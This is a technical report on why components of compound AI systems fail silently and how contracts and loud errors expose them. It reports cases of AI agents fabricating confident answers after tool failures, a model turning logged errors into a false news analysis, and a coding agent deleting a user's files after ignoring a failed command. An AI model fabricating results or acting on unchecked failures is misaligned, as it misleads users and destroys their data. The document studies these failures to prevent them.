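# Designing AI system components that fail visibly and can be tested on their own

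## What it means for a component to fail loudly

Many AI products are what engineers call compound AI systems, made of several parts that work together. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's records, for example, may combine a language model with a search engine over documents, tools that fetch live data, and ordinary code that passes results between them. Each part with a defined input and output is called a component or module. Designers have to decide what information the rest of the system receives when a component fails. A component fails loudly when it reports the failure at its interface, in a form that its caller or a human operator can act on. It fails silently when it keeps producing output and every automatic indicator looks normal. The engineering case for loud failure comes from research on fault-tolerant computers in the 1980s.

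A small question-answering system for a retailer's staff shows the difference. A coordinating program receives each question. A retriever finds the best-matching passages in the company's documents, and a sales tool reads rows from the company's sales records. A language model then uses the question, passages and rows to write an answer. Suppose an employee asks for total revenue, the correct figure is $48,750, and the sales tool stops halfway through reading the sales file.

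If the tool fails loudly, it compares the number of rows it read with the number the file should hold, finds half of them missing and returns an error. The coordinating program can then try again or tell the employee that the figure is unavailable. If the tool fails silently, it returns the rows it has with a success status, and the model adds them up and answers $32,000. No program has crashed, the response time is normal, and the employee has a precise figure that is about a third too low. Both amounts come from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which reports on 2,100 runs of AI agents (language models that call tools in a loop) with deliberately caused tool faults. The $32,000 answer was recorded after a truncated read.

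### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "failure", "error" and "fault" are interchangeable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

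In the retailer's system, the fault might be a dropped network connection. The error is the half-filled list of rows in the tool's memory. The tool fails only when it hands that list over as if it were complete. Many errors never lead to a failure. If the employee had asked about the first sale in the file, the missing rows would have made no difference. The tool's failure becomes an external fault for the model, which produces its own error (a wrong sum) and then fails by giving that sum to the employee. The tool is the easiest place to break this chain because it can check how many rows the file should hold, while the model receives only a list of sales.

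Avižienis and colleagues also separate signalled failures from unsignalled ones, which is close to the distinction between loud and silent. The signal depends on a detection mechanism, which can itself fail by missing a real loss of service or raising a false alarm. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives a narrower test for agents and their tools. A failure is silent only if the call appears successful, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or user. For example, if a tool returns half a sales file with a clear note that the rest is missing, the failure is not silent.

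### Stopping, and carrying on with less

The strictest form of loud failure is the fail-stop processor. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defines it as a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) explains why halting alone is not enough. Another processor has to take over the work, so it must be able to detect that the first one has halted and read the state it saved. Schneider's design therefore also requires a failure status that other processors can read and storage that survives the failure.

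Real processors have none of these properties, so Schneider built an approximation. To withstand up to *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program, and another 2*k* + 1 storage processes detect wrong results by comparing what the processors try to write. Any disagreement halts the whole group. The guarantee no longer holds if *k* + 1 processors fail together, and no finite amount of hardware removes that limit.

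In this report, a "silent failure" in an AI system means that a component delivers wrong output, as in the revenue example. "Fail-silent" means nearly the opposite. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) describes a node that checks itself and either functions correctly or stops functioning once it detects an internal failure, so it gives correct output or none. Avižienis and colleagues likewise use "silent failure" only for cases in which no service reaches the interface.

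A fail-fast component stops and reports as soon as it detects an error, and leaves recovery to its caller. Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced service after a fault, whether or not anyone hears of the reduction. The sales tool could behave in any of these ways when its read breaks off:

| Behaviour | What the sales tool does | What the coordinating program gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Halts before any row leaves it | No rows, a readable record of the halt, and the saved state |
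| Fail-silent | Halts | Nothing, so it has to infer the failure from a timeout |
| Fail-fast | Reports the error and stops | An error message at once |
| Graceful degradation, reported | Returns last month's stored total | An old total with its date |
| Graceful degradation, unreported | Returns last month's stored total | An old total that looks current |
| Silent failure | Returns half the rows | Half the rows and a success status |

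If a component degrades without reporting it, it has still failed silently for the employee who reads the answer. Engineers call serving the stored total "failing stale", as opposed to "failing closed" (refusing the request) or "failing open" (letting it through unchecked).

### Gray's case for modules that stop

The word "fail-fast" already appears among the keywords of Schneider's paper. Its best-known defence is a report by Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, starts from availability, the share of time in which a system delivers service. It depends on the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

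availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A conventional system of the period failed about once every two weeks and took 90 minutes to recover, so it was available for 336 of every 337.5 hours, or 99.6% of the time. That availability was too low for hospitals and steel mills. A designer can raise it by making failures rarer or repair faster, and a spare module that takes over within seconds makes repair look almost instantaneous.

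Spare components help only if the system can detect when to switch to them. Gray compared Tandem's machines with an early theoretical model by the mathematician John von Neumann, which needed 20,000-fold redundancy to run for 100 years between failures. Electronic systems in 1985 achieved very high availability with two copies of each part. Gray attributed the difference to modularity. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine, whereas in a modular machine it affects one module, which "either functions properly or stops". Stopping matters as much as containing the failure, because if one of two copies keeps running and returns wrong results, nothing triggers the switch to the other copy, and a caller who sees two different answers cannot tell which is right.

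Gray's figures for disc drives show how much pairing can improve availability. A single drive had a hard fault about once a year. With a pair, data become unavailable only if the second drive fails before the first is repaired. Assuming independent failures and 24-hour repairs, Gray estimated that this would happen less than once in 1,000 years. Tandem's field records for more than 20,000 discs showed more than 5 million hours, or over 570 years, between double failures.

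Hardware was already the smallest source of outages, so Gray applied the same rule to software. A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and on any error it signals failure and stops. Because such modules might be "stopping all the time", Gray's design keeps a second process ready to resume the work within milliseconds. This works only if the retry succeeds, and Gray conjectured that it usually would, because bugs that survive testing tend to depend on rare timing or load. In Gray's only experiment on the question, which used the error logs of one program on several dozen systems, one of 132 software faults recurred when the second process retried the operation. The report also cites a study of IBM's MVS/XA operating system, whose recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of the cases they handled. Both results suggest that recovery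 usually works, but the success rates differ widely. A retry would let the retailer's sales tool recover from a dropped connection, but not from an incomplete file.

### Three meanings of "failure transparency"

"Failure transparency" could describe a component that exposes its own failures, but the phrase has two older meanings. In distributed computing, it means hiding failures from users. *Failure Transparency in Stateful Dataflow Systems (Technical Report)* (2024) describes an abstraction that masks failures and the recovery from them, so that users can ignore both. In AI governance, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) use the phrase to mean that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why.

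A system can satisfy the Asilomar principle of failure transparency and still fail silently, because an investigator can sometimes establish the cause from logs months later even though no component reported anything at the time. In distributed systems, "failure transparency" means hiding failures from users, which is compatible with loud components and often depends on them. Tandem's customers rarely noticed a failed process because the process had reported its failure to the surrounding system. The term "loud failure" avoids this ambiguity.

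### Gray failure

Gray's scheme assumes that a module either works or has stopped, but engineers at large cloud providers found many failures in between. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and attributes most of them to such failures. (The name refers to the colour, not to Jim Gray.) It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own failure detector reports that it is healthy. Automatic repair relies on the detector, so no repair begins.

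In one of their cases, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. The detector relied on heartbeats, small regular messages that confirm a machine is running. These travelled by a local route that the bug did not affect, so they kept arriving, and the failure went undetected until customers complained. The sales tool could fail in the same way if the coordinating program checked it once a minute with an empty request. The tool would answer every check while every real read returned incomplete data.

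Redundancy can increase the harm from components that malfunction without stopping. If a request fans out to *m* servers through a network with *n* interchangeable core switches, the chance that it crosses one particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 4 switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7%. Traffic is rerouted when a switch stops, but not when it stays up and drops packets at random, so a switch with this fault delays nearly every request. Each additional switch is another that might fail this way. *Gray Failure*, a talk by Li and Huang (2024), still attributed the major availability breakdowns in cloud systems to subtle faults of this kind, seven years after the paper of the same title.

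Huang and colleagues classify cases by whether the application and the detector each detect a problem. If neither does, they count no failure, or at most a latent one. The $32,000 answer belongs in that category. The detector registers a working tool, and the model, which is the tool's immediate user, receives a plausible list of sales. A cloud customer with a dead network connection knows something is wrong and can complain, but the employee has no such clue. This makes a silent failure in an AI system harder to discover than an ordinary gray failure.

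### Why a learned model has no natural error signal

When conventional code cannot continue, such as when it tries to open a missing file or divide by zero, it raises an exception unless someone has suppressed it. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts this with machine learning systems, which "tend to fail silently" when their inputs differ from their training data.

The reason lies in the form of the computation. A classifier turns its input into one score *z* for each label on a fixed list, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities:

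*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A classifier's output probabilities always add up to one. A network trained to recognise the ten digits will still spread all of its probability over those digits when given a photograph of a shoe. A language model likewise spreads its probability over its vocabulary for each word or word fragment, so almost any input leads to a well-formed continuation. A typical retriever ranks passages by similarity and returns the top few even if none is relevant. None of these calculations produces an error in such cases, as trying to open a missing file would.

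Training does little to teach a model to signal that an image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the training data for models that read images never include a question whose image is absent or belongs to something else, so the models are never taught the correct behaviour. Guessing can also succeed, since on 46.1% of the test questions at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. When the image is missing, models describe one anyway. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images, so a reader who has only the text cannot detect the fault from its style.

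Missing text produces the same effect. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

Tools add to the problem when they report success for requests they did not carry out. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four searches to one commercial database. With the vendor's own spelling, "vp", and a size range of "51,200", the search returned 28,417 records. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned none. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out. All four replies carried the standard HTTP success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*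 (2026) found that 11 of 15 public research services reported success for at least one plausible but mistaken request, and that agents without protection gave wrong answers in 74.0% of its tests.

A model can respond much more honestly to a failed tool call when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return unusable data. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value the data could not support or blamed an invented policy. Under their main prompt, none of the responses was dishonest when the tool returned an error status. When it returned "ok" with an unusable value, between 3.5% and 45.3% of responses were dishonest, depending on what the tool returned in place of the real value.

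Kaynar and colleagues tested four other models and found a difference in the same direction, though less clear-cut. Truncated but plausible data led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure, but 15.3% still ended in fabrication. Their tasks took several steps and offered other routes to an answer, so an agent had more chances to go wrong after the refusal. Truncation was the most harmful fault in their experiment but among the least harmful in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, which left a visible gap, whereas an agent can still add up half a table of sales. Neither group tested the strongest models of 2026, but greater capability did not remove the problem among the models they did test. DeepSeek-V4 recovered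 from faults most often in Kaynar's experiment, yet it still fabricated answers in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data.

A model can also decline to answer, without any error message, if its instructions allow it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied passages. When given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. But when the retriever missed the relevant passage, the same instruction also led the model to decline questions it answered correctly with no passages, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for.

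## How errors inside AI systems go unseen

A component that fails silently often leaves some trace of its error, such as a line in a log or a field in a status file, but the trace never reaches anyone who could act on it. The fullest record of this comes from a single personal assistant, described in *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026). The assistant collects notes and articles, has language models summarise them, and sends the results to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. It runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. By the end of the study it had about 40 scheduled jobs, models from eight providers, 4,286 unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 other automatic checks.

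Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which this system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu traced each incident's chain of causes from the first fault to what the owner saw. Wu then sorted them by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism recurred in unrelated jobs.

| Wu's class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | A macOS text tool stopped on malformed characters and took the monitoring script down for seven days |
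| Assumptions that do not hold in production | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | A logged error message became an industry analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule |

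### Errors caught and discarded

Programmers often wrap a risky operation in code that catches any exception, so that one failure does not crash the whole program. This hides the error if the code then carries on as though the operation had worked. In an example from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a function tries to save some data and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save succeeds. A failed save leaves only a warning in a log.

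In Wu's system, this happened to the checks that were supposed to find failures. A check could pass, fail, or crash before producing a result. The program that summarised the results counted only failures, so it ignored crashed checks and the audit printed that all its rules held. A similar bug lasted for months. The program that ran the checks looked for each check's code under one field name, but 67 checks had it under another. For each of those, the program ran empty code, which raises no error, and recorded a pass. Wu found the bug after deliberately breaking something that a new check protected and seeing the check still pass.

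Microsoft has had the same problem. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents at the company between June 2020 and February 2024. In one type of case, an invalid model reached a live service, the error-handling code suppressed the exception, and the model kept answering requests. Mistakes in handling exceptions caused 6.3% of the high-severity incidents they examined.

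Automation can copy a mistake into many places at once. One of Wu's tools inserted a new validation step into eight scripts but left out a line the step needed to run. The step crashed in all eight. A guard in each script caught the crash and skipped the validation, so the scripts failed open while every test passed.

Parris suggests that AI coding tools make error-hiding code more common. A scan found 0.435 serious error-hiding patterns per file in 955 files attributed to AI tools, against 0.242 in 955 files written by people. Parris attributes the difference to training on feedback from human raters, who mark down a program that crashes more than one that returns a wrong result. In this account, the training leads models to write code that hides errors. The scan is evidence of a difference between the two sets of files, but it did not test the cause. It also relied on Parris's own tool,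 which can flag code that hides an error for a good reason.

### Errors that lose their cause on the way

An error can also reach a person in a useless form. On two consecutive days, Wu's evening digest failed with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic code meaning that one server received a bad reply from another. The cause was an exhausted free quota at the backup model provider. After repeated errors, a circuit breaker (a switch that stops calls to a failing component) had cut off the main provider, and the daytime jobs then used up the backup's quota before the evening digest ran.

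The reply from further up the chain contained this explanation, but three programs in turn removed it:

1. The adapter, which translates between the system and its model providers, wrapped the reply in a 502 error.
2. The proxy that received the 502 kept the short text of the exception and never read the body of the reply.
3. The client that had asked for the digest reduced what remained to a status code and a standard phrase.

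Each step is an ordinary way to handle an error, but together they left the owner with nothing to act on. Wu counts this as a silent failure even though an alert arrived. He concedes that other observers might classify two or three of the 22 incidents differently.

A delay between the fault and the first visible error can also hide the cause. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures in gateways, the programs that route requests to several model providers. In one of them, a model made two tool calls at once and the gateway gave both the same index number, so the client joined their arguments into one malformed string and saved it in the conversation history. The client received a parsing error only on the next turn, when it sent the history back. The error looked like a network problem, and developers found the real cause only after someone read the raw data stream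 by hand.

### Fallbacks that run unannounced

A fallback keeps a service running when its main mechanism fails, so the failure can go unnoticed for a long time. One of Wu's components looked for a required registry file in three places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth. The component switched to a mode without filtering and stayed in it for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log line. The unit tests passed throughout because their author had arranged the test files using the same wrong assumption about where the registry file would be.

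In another incident, a weekly job used a language model to write a review. When the call failed, a simple text filter took over and sent out leftover headings as the review. The job's status file still recorded that a language model had produced the text, because the program wrote that value every time. The filter's output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

A company can also decide not to announce a fallback. According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safety filters that switched flagged requests to an older model. Users of applications such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received no notice of the switch, so they could have judged Fable 5 by the older model's answers. Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, after complaints.

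### Jobs that never run

Monitoring programs usually look for signs of trouble in other programs' output, but a program that never starts produces no output. The developers of Wu's system built, tested and deployed a new daily analysis job and added it to the list of registered jobs. Nobody completed the last step of adding it to the schedule for cron, the program that starts jobs at set times.

Several smaller faults kept the omission hidden. A pre-deployment checker looked for only one of the two warnings of a mismatch between the list and the schedule. The program that installed new schedule lines did not check whether the installation had worked. It also accepted any line count that was not too low, so it showed a green tick after cron had rejected a change. The missing job produced no log for a monitor to scan. Wu's remedy was a program that detects missing jobs by comparing the list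 of registered jobs with the actual schedule at every audit.

The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days and began when backups to an external disk started failing. macOS blocks scheduled programs from such disks unless the owner grants permission. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks, partly because the same rule blocked the diagnostic tools. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Their output was the same for an empty disk as for one they had no permission to read. Ye and Dang found a similar ambiguity in a commercial database.

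Alarms can also fail together. When the gateway that carried the assistant's messages went down for nine hours, a quiet-hours filter suppressed the emergency alerts, a monitoring program logged a warning but did not send it, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was working.

### Fail-plausible output

When an ordinary program receives an error message in place of data, it usually stops or produces obvious nonsense. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about it. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a failure in which the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent, suited to its context and false. The clearest example came from a nightly job that looked for themes across about 290 notes. In its first stage, a model extracted "signals" from the notes. In the second, a model combined the signals into a digest for the owner. One night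 the job went wrong as follows:

1. Some text collected from the web contained a lone surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a character and is invalid by itself.
2. The program that was writing the request to the model reached the surrogate, raised an exception and stopped, leaving half a request.
3. The adapter received the half-request and rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
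4. The first stage logged this message, but its logging function wrote to standard output, the channel through which a program returns its results. Diagnostic messages belong on a separate channel called standard error.
5. The script that had started the first stage took everything on standard output to be signals and stored it. The store filled with copies of the error message.
6. The second stage gave these messages to a model and asked it to find signals that connected different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.)
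7. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

No such crisis existed, and every test was passing. The adapter had failed loudly in step 3 by refusing the bad request and giving a reason, but steps 4 and 5 turned that report into data before any model saw it. Reporting errors correctly is of little use if the caller puts the report in the wrong place. The most important of Wu's several repairs was a single operator, `>&2`, which sends log messages to standard error.

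The model would probably have done better if the message had arrived as an error. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents that plan tasks across large collections of tools, agents never passed the text of an explicit error to another tool as if it were a value. But when a broken tool returned a plausible value, agents reused it in 42.2% of their follow-up steps, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. Even after an explicit error, agents sometimes kept looking for tools that could use the output the failed tool should have produced.

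Kaynar and colleagues call it "silent ingestion" when an agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds an answer on them. In 554 of their 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the tool call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. When they changed only what the failed tool returned, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% of runs with a plain statement that the data were unavailable. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the fabrication rate across all types of fault from 17.3% to 25.6%.

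True information can have the same effect if it appears in the wrong context. In another of Wu's incidents, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the owner to change a security setting in macOS. On another evening, a model received a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project and wrongly announced that the project had released a new version.

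The economist Brad DeLong, who also runs an assistant on OpenClaw, describes a similar failure in *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*. He writes that the assistant twice reported having no new briefs to send, then announced about three hours later that it had completed one. The brief had existed since 3 July 2026, and nothing new had happened.

An undetected error may do more damage when an AI agent can act on it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI had permanently deleted his files. According to a news account in the database, Gupta had asked the assistant to move a folder's contents into a new folder. The command to create the new folder failed, but the assistant did not detect the failure and continued as though the folder existed.

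### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the cause of nearly every incident into three parts. The trigger is the outside event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. In the "platform crisis", the trigger was the lone surrogate, and the amplifier was the logging function that put error messages among the results. The concealer was the lack of any check on the second stage's input, so a digest based on error messages looked like any other night's digest.

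The same division applies to the $32,000 revenue answer. The dropped connection is the trigger. The sales tool amplifies it by returning half the rows with a success status, and the model's precise, well-phrased total conceals the failure.

The division helps an engineer decide what to repair. Only removing surrogates from incoming text would have prevented this chain from recurring, but an expired password or a timeout would still have put an error message among the signals. Redirecting the log messages blocked that route for every error. Wu argues that triggers are unlimited, whereas a system has a finite number of amplifiers and concealers, all under its developers' control. In Wu's record, every failure that recurred did so after a repair that addressed only the trigger. One of these was the missing line in the eight scripts. Wu had fixed the same omission in another script two days earlier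 but had done nothing to prevent it elsewhere.

Another of Wu's incidents shows a common way that AI systems amplify small errors. A program read a model's output by line number, assuming that each item would take up exactly three lines. When the model occasionally left a line out, every later field moved up by one, and the owner received messages with a row of separator characters in place of the title. A program that looked for labelled fields would have lost at most one field.

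### How long failures last and who finds them

Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the gateway outage in the same paper was shorter. The 13-hour case began when the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a reserved filename. When that file contained any text, the system prompted the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and the gateway removed the code word from outgoing messages. The owner therefore received no replies for 13 hours, even though every component worked as designed.

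How long a failure went unnoticed had little to do with how complicated the faulty code was. Tests or the next run usually caught mistakes within a single program quickly. The longest-lasting failures involved things that no test covered, such as differences between the developers' machine and the one that ran the assistant, or between the list of jobs and the actual schedule. Wu estimates that detecting a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

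A person discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but Wu's sample included only silent incidents, which excluded failures that tests caught early. The 70% figure also depends on an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour each week to read the system's output as a user would.

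The study is also limited to one system on one computer. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the AI model that helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent reviewer checked their work. The sample leaves out any failure that was still silent when the study ended, so the longest silences may be missing. Wu does not expect the frequencies to hold for other systems. The mechanisms are better supported, because Wu published a full account of each incident and other systems have failed in similar ways.

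In a study of Microsoft, a much larger operation, Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The share for AI services is lower than Wu's, as expected for a sample that includes loud failures. Some of the gap between the two kinds of service reflects immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools made for other services. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% against 3.8%. The data end in February 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

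People still need to notice problems that thorough testing misses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a change to Claude Code that was meant to save money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted reasoning again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

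*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the broadest count of such incidents. It covers 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, all involving at least two interacting AI components. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as the 12-minute average for crashes.

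In one case, a company's search system used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so a program can compare passages by meaning. A scheduled job switched to a new embedding model for the documents but kept the old one for the questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned its usual number of passages, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

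Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Their data therefore omits failures that nobody noticed, so their figures for the share of silent failures and the time to detection are probably too low. Pandey and Singh point out that public bug trackers and incident reports in general have this bias, since monitoring finds loud failures and engineers write up what they find. Two of their own five cases were silent. In one, parallel conversations overwrote each other's history, and they discovered it only because they were already measuring whether the model's replies stayed consistent.

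The details in Paul and Nandy's paper also call for some caution. Outsiders cannot check the anonymised company reports, and one incident cannot have happened as described. The paper attributes lost results to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one. Both languages store those two decimals as the same number, so the comparison that supposedly failed would have succeeded. The large gap between silent failures and crashes does not depend on that case, but the exact figures deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

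### Failures that users let pass

Users often give no sign of noticing a bad answer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. They judged that 62,557 contained a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of having noticed. In 12% the user reacted, for example by correcting the model or repeating the request, and in 9% the user reacted to some problems but missed others. A company that relied on complaints would have learned of problems in only about a fifth of the conversations that contained a failure.

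The most common pattern among the silent users was what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", in which the user stops replying with the problem unsolved. Some of these users may have noticed that the answer was wrong. In other conversations, the model answered a different question from the one the user meant, or confidently stated something false that the user accepted. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react. In longer conversations alone, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is a better estimate of how often users who stayed let a failure pass.

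Both figures depend on AI judges. Models first labelled events in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided from these labels alone whether there had been a failure. GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict in 94% of 10,000 test conversations, but it used the same labels. Agreement fell to 86% when both models read the conversations directly.

The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but we can learn little about users from this result because no users read the new answers. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers as well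 as those of the other models.

Users' reactions also varied with the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see whether it works.

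## Checks at the boundary between components

An employee who receives a revenue figure usually can't test it as a programmer can test code by running it, so engineers try to catch bad output earlier, where one component passes it to the next. A check at that boundary compares the output with a contract, which states what a component accepts and what it must return.

The term "contract" comes from "design by contract", a method for conventional software that Bertrand Meyer introduced in the 1980s. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a contract is a triple (*V*, *A*, *G*). *V* is the set of variables the contract covers, *A* is what the component may assume about its surroundings, and *G* is what it guarantees. A component breaks its contract only if *A* holds and *G* does not, so the contract shows which component is at fault.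 For example, if the coordinating program asks the retailer's sales tool about a shop that does not exist, the coordinating program is at fault and the tool only has to refuse the request. The tool is at fault if it returns only half the rows for a valid request.

In Meyer's setting, a broken guarantee points to a defect in code that a programmer can find and repair. A language model's output varies from run to run, so *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model and has a separate program, out of the model's reach, check each result. Verma (2026) notes in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that with a language model, the caller can only respond to a violation by running the model again, so the wording of the error becomes input to the next attempt.

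### What a contract contains

A contract for the retailer's question-answering system might include these terms:

| Term | Example | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Each amount is a decimal number | "n/a" in place of an amount |
| Range | No sale has a future date | A swapped day and month |
| Unit | Amounts are in US dollars | Cents added up as dollars |
| Completeness | The row count matches the file's header | A read that broke off halfway |
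| Version | Passages and questions use the same embedding model | A half-finished change of model |
| Provenance | The result names its source file and the time of reading | An old total that looks current |
| Errors | The tool may return any of four named errors | A failure the caller has no code to handle |

The version term would have prevented the nine-day failure in Paul and Nandy's collection, which came from mismatched embedding models. Comparing the models' version labels takes almost no time and would have stopped the first search. Interfaces need version numbers as well. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends raising the major version number whenever a change would break existing callers, and keeping the old version running while they switch.

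Provenance matters most when several components build on one another's claims. In *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (2026), a design for managing supply chains with map data, each claim carries its coordinate system, the period for which it holds, evidence identifiers, source versions and validation status. A step does not proceed if it has an unresolved input.

For the sales tool, the contract could look like this in pseudocode:

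```
get_sales(shop, first_day, last_day) -> Sales | SalesError

requires:
    shop is in the list of shops
    first_day <= last_day <= today

Sales:
    rows            list of (sale_id, day, amount)
    currency        "USD"
    rows_expected   count from the file's header
    source          file name, file version, time of reading

ensures:
    length(rows) == rows_expected

SalesError:
    kind        INCOMPLETE_READ | NO_ACCESS | BAD_REQUEST | RATE_LIMIT
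    message     "read 410 of 820 rows"
    cause       the original error, unchanged ("connection reset")
    next_call   a tool call that may fix the problem, or none
```

The tool returns either a complete `Sales` object or a complete `SalesError`. In a programming language that enforces such types, code that ignores the error case does not compile. The `cause` field keeps the original error, so it cannot be reduced to a generic "502" before a person sees it.

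### Errors the caller can act on

The `next_call` field exists because agents take the advice in error messages literally. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 included a next step, and half of those steps depended on something the server could not detect, such as whether the caller could open a terminal, which many agents cannot do because they can only call tools.

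Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models that could act only through tools. In one set of 24 scenarios, the agent's login had expired and one of its tools could renew it. The agents recovered in 82% of trials when the error message stated only the cause, 45% when it also told them to run a terminal command, and 84% when it named the login tool. GPT-6 Astra had the largest drop with the terminal command, from 75% to 6%. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user, although the login tool was available to it.

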